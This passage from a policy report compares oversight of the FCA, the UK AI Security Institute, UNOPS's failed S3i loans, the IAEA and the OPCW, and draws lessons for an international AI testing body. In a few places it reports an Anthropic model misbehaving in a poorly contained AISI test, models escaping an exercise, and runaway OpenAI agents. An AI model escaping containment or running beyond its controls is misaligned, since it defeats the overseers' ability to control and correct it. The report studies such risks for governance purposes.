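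Both investigators had a stake in the findings, because AISI had built the badly contained test and Anthropic had built the model that misbehaved in it. Each was candid about its own part, and together they published far more than the FCA did about LCF in its first three months. But neither could judge itself from the outside, the way Gloster judged the FCA. In August, AISI recognised this gap and announced that it intended to work with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, on an outside review whose scope they were still settling. AISI's list of publications included no such review by 26 October, though METR could publish one separately. METR also has an agreement with Anthropic that gives it wide access to staff and records, but that agreement concerns incidents in Anthropic's own testing.

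In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) reported AISI's incident to the Commons on 7 September, along with incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Members of Parliament were more interested in the companies. On 4 September Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee, had sent him four questions about OpenAI's runaway agents and about whether the reporting rules were adequate. Her letter, published in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), did not mention AISI's incident, which the institute had disclosed a month earlier.

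The same letter does show how closely a legislature can examine a conflict of interest. Matt Clifford, chair of the state research funder ARIA, had taken a senior role at Anthropic and planned to keep both posts. Onwurah asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing, what stopped ARIA's commercial information from reaching Anthropic, and whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal to solve. Nobody outside the UN could ask such questions about the UN's scientific panel and expect a minister to reply by a fixed date.

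In October, the Commons committee that covers business and science began a long inquiry into AI safety and heard from AISI and senior officials, according to the BIST Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and set three conditions for restarting them: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of every such exercise, and a review of how it designs them. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity authority, and could resume most of its testing. Pausing the tests and publishing the conditions were sensible steps, but AISI both set the conditions and announced that it had met them. Under a hold point, it would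 have needed someone else's consent to restart.

Ministers also want to change the law. On 12 October Narayan promised amendments to a cybersecurity bill that would cover reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses and make sure that serious ones can be properly reviewed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. These rules would have made a difference here only if they applied to a government tester as well as to companies. Burnham has since announced a Cabinet committee to oversee the government's AI work (LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*). Its members will be ministers, so it adds coordination but little independence.

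### Where national checks also fall short

No British court or auditor can fix AISI's dependence on the companies it tests. Anthropic gave AISI no access to its Mythos 5.1 model before its release on 1 September, four weeks after the incident report. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a committee chair by letter that no organisation outside the United States had access, which suggests that Anthropic was not punishing AISI for the report. Later that month, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the White House asked both companies to hold back new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. By mid-October AISI was testing the newest models again. An international body that relied on voluntary access would be exposed to the same pressure, and the government applying it might also sit on the body's board.

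National checks also work best for people at home. AISI has no special immunity, so anyone harmed by its test could in principle sue the British government, although proving negligence would be hard. A complaint about poor administration goes to the Parliamentary Ombudsman through an MP, and the complainant must generally live in Britain or have suffered the treatment there. A software maintainer in another country might have neither an MP nor an ombudsman. Nearly everyone an international AI body could harm is in that position.

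The power to overhaul a public body can also be used either to disrupt it or to correct its failures. Burnham could announce a new home for AISI in an afternoon. An international organisation's treaty protects it from such disruption, but also from rapid correction. The Treasury could order the Gloster investigation on its own authority, whereas a board of governments would have to agree to an investigation, and a member whose company had gained from the failure would have a say.

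| Check | Financial Conduct Authority | AI Security Institute | Typical international organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Judicial review and tribunal appeals; almost no claims for damages | Judicial review and lawsuits against the government | Immune unless it waives immunity; arbitration for contractors |
| Legislature | Treasury Committee questions its leaders; Parliament can rewrite its statute | Commons committees question its officials and its minister | An assembly of governments; national parliaments can hold only their own ministers to account |
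| Auditor | National Audit Office | National Audit Office, through the parent department | An external auditor the members choose, often one member's audit office |
| Budget | Levy on the firms it regulates | Ministers allocate it and Parliament approves it | Members' contributions, which a large member can delay or withhold |
| Dismissal of the head | Treasury, on narrow grounds, or by not renewing the contract | Government, under its employment rules | Board or assembly, if the rules allow it and enough members agree |
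| Complaints from outsiders | Independent commissioner, who can recommend payment | Parliamentary Ombudsman, mainly for people in Britain | Whatever procedure the organisation has chosen to create |
| Power to order an inquiry | Treasury | Ministers | Board or assembly, by agreement among members |

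## UNOPS: a failed investment fund under the United Nations' standard controls

The British Treasury could order an inquiry into the FCA, but most organisations in the UN system rely on much the same set of internal controls. The UN Office for Project Services (UNOPS) formally had nearly all of these controls when it lent $58.8 million to one group of linked companies between 2018 and 2020. By November 2022 the group had repaid $6.2 million.

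### The standard controls

The oversight office that does internal audit usually also investigates misconduct. In the UN Secretariat, this is the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), which the General Assembly set up in 1994 and which reports to both the Assembly and the Secretary-General. Agencies such as UNOPS have their own smaller offices. UN bodies normally have an audit advisory committee too. The Board of Auditors, made up of the heads of three countries' national audit offices, is the external auditor of the UN and its funds and programmes. Managers also keep a risk register, which lists what could go wrong and who is responsible for each risk.

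The Joint Inspection Unit, a small team of independent inspectors, covers 28 organisations across the UN system and can only recommend changes. Two of its reviews examined the controls. Afifi (2019), in *Review of audit and oversight committees in the United Nations system*, compared 18 committees with 13 criteria of good practice. (One committee can serve several organisations, so some of the other ten also have one.) She recommended that governing bodies write each committee's independence, and its duty to report to them, into its terms of reference.

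The organisations accepted her recommendations only in part. Some had set up their committees to advise the executive head and replied that they could not act on the recommendations as worded, according to comments the United Nations published. These organisations most needed the change, and UNOPS had such a committee.

The General Assembly had also endorsed organisation-wide risk management for the UN system. Kamioka and Cronin (2020), in *Enterprise risk management*, recommended that governing bodies discuss risk in their meetings at least once a year. A board cannot use a risk register to challenge managers if only the managers read it. UNOPS had also adopted the three lines model. In 2026 the Unit is reviewing how the UN system uses that model, according to UN Today, a magazine for international civil servants.

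### From surplus fees to loans

UNOPS, based in Copenhagen, manages construction projects and buys supplies for UN agencies, governments and development banks. It funds itself with the fees it charges these clients and adds any surplus to its reserves.

The fullest public account of how UNOPS turned its surplus into loans is KPMG's *Third-party review of effectiveness of the UNOPS oversight mechanisms* (2022). KPMG held close to 100 interviews and read minutes, contracts and emails. It did not carry out a forensic investigation or see the UN investigators' report, so its account is stronger on procedures than on motives.

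UNOPS's reserves grew from $159 million in 2017 to $360 million in 2021. Its operations almost tripled between 2014 and 2021 while its administrative costs rose only slightly. Part of the surplus therefore came from spending too little on staff and systems, including those that might have monitored the money.

Grete Faremo, a former Norwegian minister, became executive director in 2014 and wanted a higher profile for an agency that few people had heard of. Her deputy, Vitaly Vanshelboim, had a strong reputation inside UNOPS for turning its finances around. They settled on impact investing, which aims to do social good and earn a return. UNOPS would pay to get projects started, and private investors would then put in much larger sums. The initiative became known as S3i, short for Sustainable Investments in Infrastructure and Innovation.

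The Executive Board, made up of 36 governments, encouraged the idea in 2015. In 2016 it supported a fund that would draw on part of the reserves to finance early-stage projects. Management provided no targets for judging the fund, and the Board approved it without any.

Consultants had meanwhile designed a careful version of S3i, with its own board, an investment committee and procedures for checking partners. KPMG considered this groundwork professional, but UNOPS did not use the procedures until it had paid out almost all the money, and it never created the investment committee.

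| Review committee endorsed the loan | Project | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Wind farm in Mexico | $8.8 million |
| March 2019 | Housing in Kenya, Ghana, India, and Antigua and Barbuda | $15 million |
| March 2019 | Several renewable energy projects | $15 million |
| October 2019 | Housing in Pakistan | $20 million |
| October 2020 | Solar plant in India, with an unrelated developer | $4.2 million |

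Faremo and Vanshelboim argued that lending in several countries would spread the risk. But everything except the Indian solar loan went to companies linked to one British businessman, David Kendrick, mainly through Sustainable Housing Solutions (SHS). Those loans all depended on his group's ability to pay.

UNOPS also promised 760,000 houses across five countries, though the scheme was still at the pilot stage. Building them would have cost between $20 billion and $50 billion, at least 500 times the $35 million that UNOPS lent for housing. Outside investors were supposed to supply the rest but never did.

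By the end of 2021 UNOPS had set aside $39 million for losses on S3i, two-thirds of what it had lent to the group. This provision was an estimate of the loss, and UNOPS could still pursue the debt. UNOPS also wrote off the 2020 interest on the housing loans.

### What the head and the deputy controlled

Faremo approved every loan on her own authority as executive director. The Board had backed the fund in general terms, and she did not need its vote on any particular borrower.

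Faremo did consult a review committee, which she chaired. It was an improvised version of the panel that normally reviews UNOPS's riskiest projects, and it had no official mandate and no investment professionals. Its other members were Vanshelboim and people who reported to him. He developed the deals, presented them to the committee, took part in its discussion as a member, and signed the contracts once Faremo had approved them. He then requested the payments from finance staff he supervised.

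UNOPS's financial rules required one person to commit money and another to verify the payment. For ordinary projects, software helps enforce such rules by preventing staff from assigning funds to a project until it has passed a review. The system could not handle loans, so staff recorded them under the corporate budget, which had no automatic controls. Vanshelboim's delegated powers even covered the release of internal audit reports.

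### The warnings, in order

In January 2019 Vanshelboim presented the plan to work with SHS. Committee members pointed out that UNOPS would depend heavily on one partner, would hold no collateral, and lacked the capacity to run projects in four countries at once. When they endorsed the loans in March, they also knew that members of one family were involved in both SHS and We Are the Oceans, a campaign group that UNOPS had awarded a $5 million grant in 2017.

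Because of the objections, UNOPS paid out $30 million instead of the planned $50 million, but it remained committed to the full amount. The committee still endorsed the loans, at times unanimously. Interviewees told KPMG that some members had felt unqualified to judge investments, yet none of them stood aside. Staff also feared that challenging the leadership would harm their careers.

In March OIOS, the UN Secretariat's oversight office, received an anonymous complaint alleging that UNOPS was lending to SHS without competition, that the background checks were rigged, and that SHS and the ocean campaign had a family connection. OIOS forwarded the complaint to UNOPS's internal audit office, noting that Vanshelboim fell under OIOS's jurisdiction but that without evidence "we can do nothing". UNOPS's auditors had no mandate to investigate the executive director or her deputy, so neither office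 investigated them.

OIOS expected an anonymous complainant to supply proof that an investigator could have found in a day. The review committee's minutes recorded the family connection, and UNOPS's lawyers had already pointed out the lack of competition.

That same month UNOPS's auditors found that money from the ocean grant had gone to related parties. They told Faremo, Vanshelboim and some members of the committee, who were the people deciding on the SHS loans. UNOPS signed the contracts on 22 March and shortly afterwards paid out the full $30 million, rather than paying in instalments tied to progress.

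The committee endorsed the $20 million for Pakistan in October. UNOPS had already signed an agreement with Pakistan's government and SHS in July, so a refusal would have embarrassed UNOPS in front of a member state.

The audit advisory committee had received pieces of information about S3i since 2015. Faremo appointed the committee's members, and it advised her rather than the Board and relied on what management chose to pass on. She told it that solid procedures for checking S3i projects were in place. The Joint Inspection Unit had criticised the committee's independence in a report that KPMG dates to 2019. UNOPS appointed three new members and merged the committee with another advisory group, and the Board accepted that the matter was closed.

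UNOPS gave the Executive Board similar reassurance, reporting for the Board's annual session in June 2020 that all UNOPS investments had "strict oversight requirements in place". In July the UN Board of Auditors reported that UNOPS had authorised the $58.8 million "without any formal governance structure or framework". By then UNOPS had lent all of it. The auditors put this criticism in their long report but gave the accounts a clean opinion, because an audit opinion covers whether accounts are accurate, not whether the spending was wise. A diplomat who read only the opinion would not have learned of the problem.

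UNOPS's auditors opened an investigation that same month, after a second anonymous complaint, this time about the Mexican wind farm. In September the auditors hired an outside firm, then paused its work because a repayment was about to fall due. The borrowers missed their deadlines in December. In January 2021 the investigators learned that they had to communicate through the general counsel's office, because people had complained to Faremo about their enquiries. The investigators finished in August and October 2021, two and a half years after the first complaint.

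Faremo told the Executive Board in June 2021 that UNOPS did "rigorous social due diligence", but KPMG found that the checks fell short of UNOPS's own policies. In July 2021, the Board of Auditors flagged $22.2 million in provisions and reported that all seven borrowers belonged to one private group. OIOS finally investigated Vanshelboim that year, and UNOPS put him on leave in December.

Management kept much from the Executive Board, and the Board had little time to spend on UNOPS. But the auditors' sentence of July 2020 was understandable without financial training, and the Board still approved a reserve for further S3i investments afterwards.

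### Exposure, penalties and recovery

The wider public learned of the case in 2022. The development news site Devex was the first outlet to report on the housing loans, according to its article *US official recommends halting funding to UNOPS amid financial probe*. Finland, which had financed S3i and hosted its office, suspended its funding. UNOPS said the money was at risk but that "no funds have been lost", according to Devex's *At UNOPS, an ambitious impact investing initiative gone wrong*. UNOPS's published accounts already included the provisions for $22.2 million.

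Mukesh Kapila, a professor who campaigns for transparency, had also written about the deals on his blog. SHS sued him for libel. Devex's *Transparency campaigner sued for libel over UNOPS allegations* quotes Kendrick as saying there was "absolutely no truth" in the allegations about SHS's dealings with UNOPS.

Faremo resigned in May 2022. Within days Chris Lu, an American ambassador to the UN, recommended that Washington pause all new funding for UNOPS until the UN released its investigation report. In June the Executive Board kept new S3i investments suspended, backed the UN's Office of Legal Affairs in recovering the money and asked for the outside reviews that KPMG then carried out. Vanshelboim was already on leave before the press reports, so journalists did not start the investigation, but their reporting reached the governments that could withhold money, and those governments acted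 faster than any of the internal controls had.

The UN dismissed Vanshelboim in January 2023, according to ABC News' *UN tribunal orders ex-official to repay $58.8 million lost in bad deals*. It also fined him a year's net base salary, demanded $63.6 million from him and withheld the papers he needed to claim his pension. He challenged all these measures before the UN's court for staff disputes.

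Three UN Dispute Tribunal judges ruled on the case in October 2024 (*UNDT/2024/072*). Vanshelboim admitted that he had hidden extensive financial dealings with Kendrick, which ABC News reports included interest-free loans and a Mercedes for his wife. The judges found that he had defrauded UNOPS and exaggerated the urgency of the deals to hurry them through.

He argued that Faremo and the committee had approved the loans. The UN Dispute Tribunal rejected this defence because he had concealed his conflict of interest from them. It held him liable for the $58.8 million that UNOPS had lent, but not for the rest of the UN's claim. It left him free to seek contributions from anyone else found responsible. It also upheld his dismissal, the fine and the withholding of his pension papers.

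He appealed the judgment, and the judges who heard the appeal in October 2025 referred it to a full bench, according to the UN Appeals Tribunal's *Outcome of Judgments rendered by the United Nations Appeals Tribunal* (2025).

A dismissed official is unlikely to have $58.8 million, so UNOPS's best hope is to recover money from the companies. UNOPS (2026) expects to need until 2027 to carry out three of the auditors' recommendations, all about recovering S3i funds. The Office of Legal Affairs and UNOPS brief the Executive Board on progress in closed sessions, according to UNOPS's *Management response to the comments in the Report of the Advisory Committee*. Secrecy may help the lawyers, but it means the clients whose fees built the reserves learn little about what has happened to the money.

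### Whether the reforms would have stopped the loans

UNOPS gave its internal audit office a new charter in August 2022. The office can now decide whom to audit or investigate, and it has unrestricted access to the Board and the audit advisory committee. Its director still reports to the executive director. The old charter also provided for access to the Board, but KPMG found that this access had not worked in practice.

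A second review, KPMG's *Third-party review of the internal control systems, risk management and overall governance* (2022), covered the rest of the organisation. It made 43 recommendations to UNOPS and five to the Executive Board, and UNOPS responded with a plan of 82 actions (UNOPS, 2025). UNOPS has since adopted a new accountability framework, which it compared with the Joint Inspection Unit's standards.

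The dates of the loans make it possible to estimate how much each kind of control could have saved:

| Control | First loan it could have affected | Most it could have saved |
|---|---|---|
| No lending until the consultants' rules and investment committee are in place | August 2018 | $58.8 million |
| Expert reviewers whom the deputy does not supervise | August 2018 | $58.8 million |
| Payment in instalments, tied to progress | August 2018 | Part of each loan |
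| Internal auditors who can investigate the deputy and go to the Board | October 2019 | $20 million |
| The Board of Auditors' criticism of July 2020 | None | Nothing |

Giving the auditors more independence would have had a limited effect. UNOPS signed the SHS contracts in the same month that the first complaint arrived. Auditors with the new charter could have alerted the Board, but unless they could also freeze payments, UNOPS would probably have paid the $30 million before any government reacted. They might have stopped the Pakistan loan, which came seven months later, if they had worked much faster than the actual investigators did.

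The committee's main objections had nothing to do with the interests Vanshelboim concealed. Lending $30 million to a single group, without collateral and in one payment, would have been reckless even if he had been honest. Defenders of UNOPS's old structure could still argue that one man deceived everyone, and that no set of rules stops a determined fraud. The judges agreed that UNOPS would not have lent the money if he had disclosed his interests.

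The Indian solar loan gives some idea of what a better process looks like. UNOPS joined a development finance institution and a private developer, and outside firms did legal, technical and financial checks. The S3i team later wrote monthly reports that tracked about 40 risks. The comparison is imperfect because the loan was much smaller and other investors had already set up the deal. Still, Vanshelboim was in charge of S3i at the time, and partners with money at stake did the checks that his subordinates had not been able to do.

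UNOPS also learned too late that a few experts could be useful. In May 2021, 11 outside investment professionals, whom Vanshelboim had chosen himself, began advising S3i and soon identified weaknesses in its business model.

### An AI body whose head can commit it

The Executive Board backed a general idea in 2016, and two years later Faremo committed the first millions without anyone having to show that UNOPS was ready to lend. The head of an international AI body could likewise sign an agreement that commits it to work it is not ready to do. Suppose the board of a testing body encourages its head to explore tests on models that can copy themselves to other computers. Two years later, the head agrees to receive such a model from a developer within a month, although the isolated computers have not arrived and the specialists have not started work. The developer has a launch date, and the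 head can treat the board's earlier encouragement as approval.

The board could prevent this by attaching a hold point to its original vote. The head could not accept the first model until the safety rules were in force, the staff were in place and a panel of experts had consented in writing. Neither the head nor anyone involved in the project should appoint, supervise or dismiss the panel's members. The same condition should cover promises to outsiders, since UNOPS had made agreements with Ghana and Pakistan before its committee considered the loans. The panel will need enough members to answer within days, because AI testing will often be urgent, whereas Vanshelboim invented much of the urgency at UNOPS.

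The board could use its risk appetite to list the kinds of model the body may hold and the safeguards it may switch off. The head would decide everything within those limits, the panel would handle cases that go beyond routine work, and the board would decide only whether to change the limits. The board should not vote on every test, because a vote among 36 governments would be slow.

If an AI body charges companies for testing, it may build up a surplus that no government has voted on, as UNOPS did. Its head should also need the board's approval to spend that surplus on a new kind of activity, however good the cause.

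Finally, someone outside the body must have the power to investigate its head and deputy. After a complaint, the investigator should check the body's own files before deciding that there is no evidence, and should be able to pause a new commitment during the check. Rivals or disgruntled staff could abuse this to delay a test, so the pause should be short, perhaps two weeks, and extended only if the investigator gives reasons. UNOPS is still trying to recover its loans seven years after the first complaint, but an AI body that loses control of a copied model will have no way to recover it.

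## The IAEA and the OPCW: inspection agencies and the independence of their heads

UNOPS's executive director could commit her organisation too easily, but the head of an inspection agency is more likely to have too little independence. A finding can anger a government that pays a fifth of the budget and has a vote on who runs the agency. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague have faced this problem for decades. The IAEA checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and the OPCW checks that states destroy their chemical weapons and make no new ones.

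The IAEA is the model people most often propose for AI. In July 2026, Accascina, a former UN development official, cited it in a plea for a UN unit to evaluate new AI models. Norway's prime minister invoked it that September. One draft treaty on AI bases a two-state council on the IAEA's Board.

### Who governs the IAEA

The General Conference is the IAEA's assembly of member states. In Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of essays on precedents for AI, the nuclear policy scholar Trevor Findlay writes that real power lies with the 35-member Board of Governors. The countries most advanced in nuclear technology keep their seats almost permanently, and the others rotate through two-year terms. The Board needs a two-thirds majority to pass the budget and a simple majority for nearly everything else, and no member has a veto.

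The Board also appoints the Director General, with the General Conference's approval, for a four-year term that it often renews. The agency's statute places the Director General under the Board's authority and forbids him to take instructions from any government, even though the Board consists of 35 governments. In practice, he must follow the Board's resolutions but treat requests from individual members only as opinions. This is harder with the United States, which provides up to a quarter of the regular budget.

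The IAEA's internal auditors and investigators work in one office, which the Director General created in 2001. Under the IAEA's *OIOS Charter* (2014), the office's director reports to the Director General, who approves the charter and the annual work plan. The Board receives the charter for information and sees the results of the office's work. The charter entitles the auditors to work without interference from managers and to have access to every document and staff member, but it has no separate route for a complaint against the Director General. UNOPS had the same gap when its auditors received a complaint about the deputy director.

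Sharing the office's results with governments seems to work for ordinary matters. The office's director briefed them in April 2026, and its latest findings included a warning that a frozen budget may scatter the agency's efforts, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 3* (2026). Governments could use that warning to argue for more money, so the Director General had no reason to mind it.

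In 2019, the IAEA was one of five organisations, out of the 28 Afifi covered, that had no independent audit committee. She noted that her unit had been recommending such committees since 2006. In its statements on audit to the Board's budget committee in May 2026, the EU thanked the internal office and the external auditor but did not mention an audit committee, which is weak evidence that the agency still has none. The budget committee is no substitute, because its members are the same governments that sit on the Board.

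The Director General has less control over the external auditor. The IAEA's financial regulations require the General Conference to appoint the auditor-general of a member state as external auditor. NDTV reported that India's Comptroller and Auditor General won the post for 2022–2027 over several other bidders. His office's report goes to the Board, which passes it on to all members.

The auditors' report published with the IAEA's *The Agency's Financial Statements for 2024* (2025) shows that the auditors are willing to challenge management. They gave the accounts a clean opinion but criticised how the agency had bought new buildings for its laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. It had awarded the contract for one building, worth about €7.7 million, without competition to a firm that had worked on the site since 2016. Later it put a larger laboratory project out to tender, received a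 single bid, failed to agree on a fixed price and turned to the same firm again. Managers replied that the pandemic had disrupted the market and that the firm's price was €3.8 million lower than the rival's. The auditors still thought the agency should have tried a second tender. The report prints the whole exchange, so any member state can judge the arguments for itself.

### How a finding becomes a conclusion

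None of these auditors decides whether the agency's verdict on a country is right. That depends on checks inside the inspection work itself.

A state first declares what nuclear material it holds and where. Inspectors then compare the declaration with what they can measure. They count and weigh items, check the seals they left on containers, and review footage from the agency's cameras. For each site the agency does a simple sum:

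material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a plant opens the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships 30 kg and has 108 kg at the end. Two kilograms are unaccounted for. Some gap is normal, because no scale is exact and material sticks to pipes, so the agency's statisticians ask whether measurement error could explain it. They also compare it with the "significant quantity", which for plutonium is 8 kg, roughly enough to make a first bomb.

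Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, because a few particles of dust can reveal that someone once enriched uranium in a room. The agency gives each cloth a code number, so the analysts do not know which country it came from. It sends samples to its own laboratory and to approved laboratories in member states, and a second laboratory can repeat the measurement.

A team assigned to the country then combines these results with satellite images and other information and writes an evaluation. Senior staff who were not involved in writing the evaluation review it. Each year the Director General gives the Board a conclusion on every inspected state. If the agency finds an inconsistency, it first asks the state to explain and may ask for another visit. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the Director General tells the Board, which votes on whether the state has broken its obligations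 and whether to refer it to the UN Security Council.

So the staff establish the facts and governments decide the consequences. An AI body should copy this division, because if governments could vote on whether a model had helped a tester design a virus, the answer would depend on which country's company had made the model.

The division does not keep politics out. The IAEA told its Board that inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared places they visited in Iran in 2019 and 2020. The Board did not find Iran in breach until 12 June 2025, when it voted 19 to three, with eleven abstentions. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day. Iranian officials accused the agency of preparing the ground for the attack, which the Director General, Rafael Grossi, denied. According to a statement by the IAEA (2026), by March 2026 Iran was letting inspectors into places that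 the attacks had spared, but was withholding reports and access that its agreement required. The agency lost some of its access even though nobody had shown its measurements to be wrong.

### Confidential data and designs

The IAEA's statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets. Under the standard inspection agreement, the agency may share specific details about a state only with the Board and with staff who need them, and may publish summaries only if the Board decides to and the states concerned agree. A state may also reject a particular inspector. That right is meant to keep out spies, but a state can also use it to keep out the people who know its facilities best, as Iran did in 2023 when it barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors.

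The IAEA's confidentiality is weakest at its Board of Governors. The Director General's quarterly reports on Iran are restricted, but news agencies regularly quote them within hours of their reaching the Board's 35 member governments. An AI body should assume that anything it sends to its board will become public, and leave out details that would help someone build a weapon or copy a product.

One clause in the standard agreement would suit AI especially well. If a state considers a plant's design particularly sensitive, inspectors must be willing to study it on the state's premises, provided that they can come back to it. An AI inspector could likewise test a model on the developer's computers without ever holding its weights. But the developer would then control the machines, and could swap the model or watch the questions. The inspector would need a way to confirm that the tested model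 is the one on sale, for example by comparing digital fingerprints of the two.

### Who regulates the agency's own laboratories

The IAEA handles plutonium and uranium at its laboratories in Seibersdorf, Austria, where it analyses samples collected by its inspectors. Austria cannot license and inspect these laboratories as it would a university's, because the agency's premises are inviolable. The founders anticipated this problem in the 1956 statute, which requires the agency to apply its safety standards to its own operations and its inspectors to check whether it does.

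The IAEA has an internal regulator in its department for nuclear safety and security that authorises and inspects work with radiation elsewhere in the agency. The regulator does not run the laboratories it oversees, and it can draw on some of the world's leading specialists in radiation safety. But both the regulator and the laboratory managers answer to the Director General. If he wanted a delayed analysis finished quickly, no outside authority could order the work to stop.

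In August 2008 pressure built up in a small sealed bottle in a safe at the IAEA's laboratory in Seibersdorf, and plutonium contaminated the storeroom. Nobody was hurt, and the agency detected no release outside the building. The IAEA informed the Austrian authorities and itself investigated the accident.

An AI body that tests dangerous models would be in the same position, but with less established safety practice to rely on. Radiation safety rests on decades of agreed dose limits, and an outsider with a detector can tell whether a room is contaminated. Rules for containing AI models are only a few years old. The British AI Security Institute, whose models escaped an exercise in July 2026, both ran the test and decided what counted as safe. An AI body could copy the clause in the IAEA's statute, but should place its internal regulator under the board and give that regulator the right to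 call in safety inspectors from a country with no stake in the test.

### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first Director-General in 1997. Member states reappointed him unanimously in 2000, a year early, for a second term that would run until May 2005.

By early 2002 the United States wanted Bustani removed. American officials accused him of financial mismanagement, demoralising his staff and launching initiatives without consulting members. Bustani and his supporters attributed this to his efforts to bring Iraq into the treaty that bans chemical weapons, which would have opened the country to his inspectors while Washington was building its case for war. Both explanations could be true. The OPCW was short of money and had cut back its inspections, though Bustani blamed governments that paid late or approved budgets that were too small.

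The United States first asked Brazil to recall him. Brazil declined because he no longer worked for its government. In March the United States proposed a motion of no confidence in him to the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council. Seventeen members voted for it, five voted against and 18 abstained, so it failed to get the required two-thirds of all members.

The United States then called a special session of the members' assembly, the Conference of the States Parties. On 22 April 2002 the Conference voted to end his appointment at once, by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Russia, China and Brazil voted against.

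The voting rules decided the outcome. The Conference needs two-thirds of members "present and voting", which excludes those that abstain. Every abstention in March had in effect helped Bustani to stay, but abstentions were not counted in April, so the votes of about a third of the OPCW's 145 members were enough to remove him.

The delegates also had to consider money. The United States was due to pay 22% of the budget, and American officials had indicated that the contribution was at risk as long as he stayed. A small country that found the accusations weak could still abstain because it thought the OPCW would not survive a fight with its largest contributor. Other agencies face the same pressure. Members owed the IAEA €124.2 million in regular contributions for 2025 and earlier, nearly a third of a year's assessment, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026),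 which warned of a serious risk to the agency's cash supply. An agency facing that risk can't easily ignore a government that attaches conditions to its payments.

### What the tribunal could repair

Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. The tribunal hears employment disputes from dozens of international organisations that have accepted its authority, including the OPCW. The OPCW argued that the judges could not review a decision of its member states. The judges rejected this argument and ruled for Bustani in Judgment 2232 in July 2003.

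The judges reasoned that a fixed term protects the independence of an organisation's head. If the states that appoint the head could end the term in their "unfettered discretion", every official would be open to political pressure. The judges accepted that serious misconduct might justify dismissal, but only after a fair procedure in which the accused can answer the charges before an independent and impartial body. Bustani had no such procedure, and the judges found the stated reasons for dismissing him extremely vague. They did not have to decide whether he had managed the OPCW badly.

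The tribunal set the dismissal aside. It awarded him the pay he would have earned until May 2005, less what he earned elsewhere, plus €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs. He had not asked for his job back, and by then Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina had held it for a year. Iraq joined the treaty in 2009, six years after the invasion.

The ruling therefore protects future heads more than it protected Bustani. A government that wants to dismiss the head of an organisation under this tribunal now knows that it needs specific charges and a hearing, and that the organisation will have to pay damages if these are missing. But three years of one official's salary, shared among all the members, would not deter a large state that wanted to remove an inspector before a war.

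The head of an AI body has to get a hearing before a dismissal takes effect. The body's treaty could require a panel of outside judges to hear the charges within, say, 60 days, while the head stays in office or goes on paid leave. Removal would then need the votes of two-thirds of all members, so abstentions would not lower the number of votes required. A deputy named in advance would take over during any leave, because a government might otherwise use the gap to install a friendlier substitute.

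The UNOPS case is a reason not to make removal much harder than this. Faremo needed more scrutiny, which an independent panel could have provided by hearing complaints against her. The same panel could have given Bustani the added protection he needed by asking the United States for evidence against him.

The panel would not help a head whom governments decline to reappoint. In 2005 the United States opposed a third term for Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's Director General, who had disputed American claims about Iraq's nuclear programme before the invasion. It found too little support and dropped its opposition, and he was reappointed. But well before any vote, a head who hopes for another term has a reason to avoid upsetting the Board.

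Ambition for a different job can have the same effect. Argentina nominated Grossi for UN Secretary-General in November 2025, while he was running the IAEA. The five permanent members of the Security Council can each veto a candidate for that post, and all five also sit on the IAEA's Board. This arrangement is poor even if Grossi has never slanted a finding. Limiting heads to a single term of six or seven years, and requiring them to step aside before campaigning for another international post, would remove much of the temptation. The drawback of a single long term is that members could no longer replace a mediocre head after four years without a confrontation.

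### A commission for leaked secrets

OPCW inspectors visit private chemical plants as well as military sites, and may learn a company's formulas or production methods. The treaty has an annex on protecting such information. Every staff member signs a secrecy agreement that lasts until five years after they leave. Governments learn at least 30 days ahead which employees will have access to their confidential data. The Director-General must investigate suspected leaks and can discipline those responsible. In serious cases, the Director-General can also waive their immunity so that a national court can try them.

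The treaty provides for a commission, usually known as the Confidentiality Commission, to settle disputes between a state and the OPCW over leaks, so neither side has to accept the other's account. The Conference appoints its 20 members for two years, four from each of the five regional groups. They serve in a personal capacity and can investigate the dispute and try to bring the two sides to a settlement.

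The Commission has met regularly but seems never to have had to settle a dispute. This could mean that the OPCW has kept its secrets well, or that states prefer to complain in private when they suspect a leak.

A similar commission for AI would give companies a reason to let inspectors in, since they would know in advance where to take a complaint. It would need three changes to protect model weights. First, companies would have to be able to complain themselves, because at the OPCW only their governments can, and a government might want to avoid a dispute. Second, the commission would need its own computer forensics experts and the right to seize logs, to find out whether anyone had copied a model. Third, the treaty would have to deal with compensation. The OPCW's annex frees the organisation from liability for leaks by its staff, and prosecuting one employee will not satisfy a company whose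 most valuable product has leaked. Member states could instead pay into an insurance fund, with a limit on each claim.

### Six ratings by one analyst

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, judged the IAEA and five arrangements for governing AI on six tests drawn from political theory, rating each as strong, adequate, strained or failing.

| Test | Rating | Main reasons |
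|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: can those bound by decisions accept the reasons for them? | Adequate | Nearly all states have consented by treaty, but enforcement is uneven |
| Accountability: must those under inspection explain themselves and face consequences? | Strong | Inspectors measure physical things, the Board debates the results and the Security Council can punish |
| Corrigibility: can an outside authority correct or stop the activity? | Strained | States can leave the nuclear treaty on 90 days' notice, and the most intrusive inspections are voluntary |
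| Non-domination: can those affected challenge decisions? | Strained | Five nuclear powers with Security Council vetoes enforce rules that do not bind them equally |
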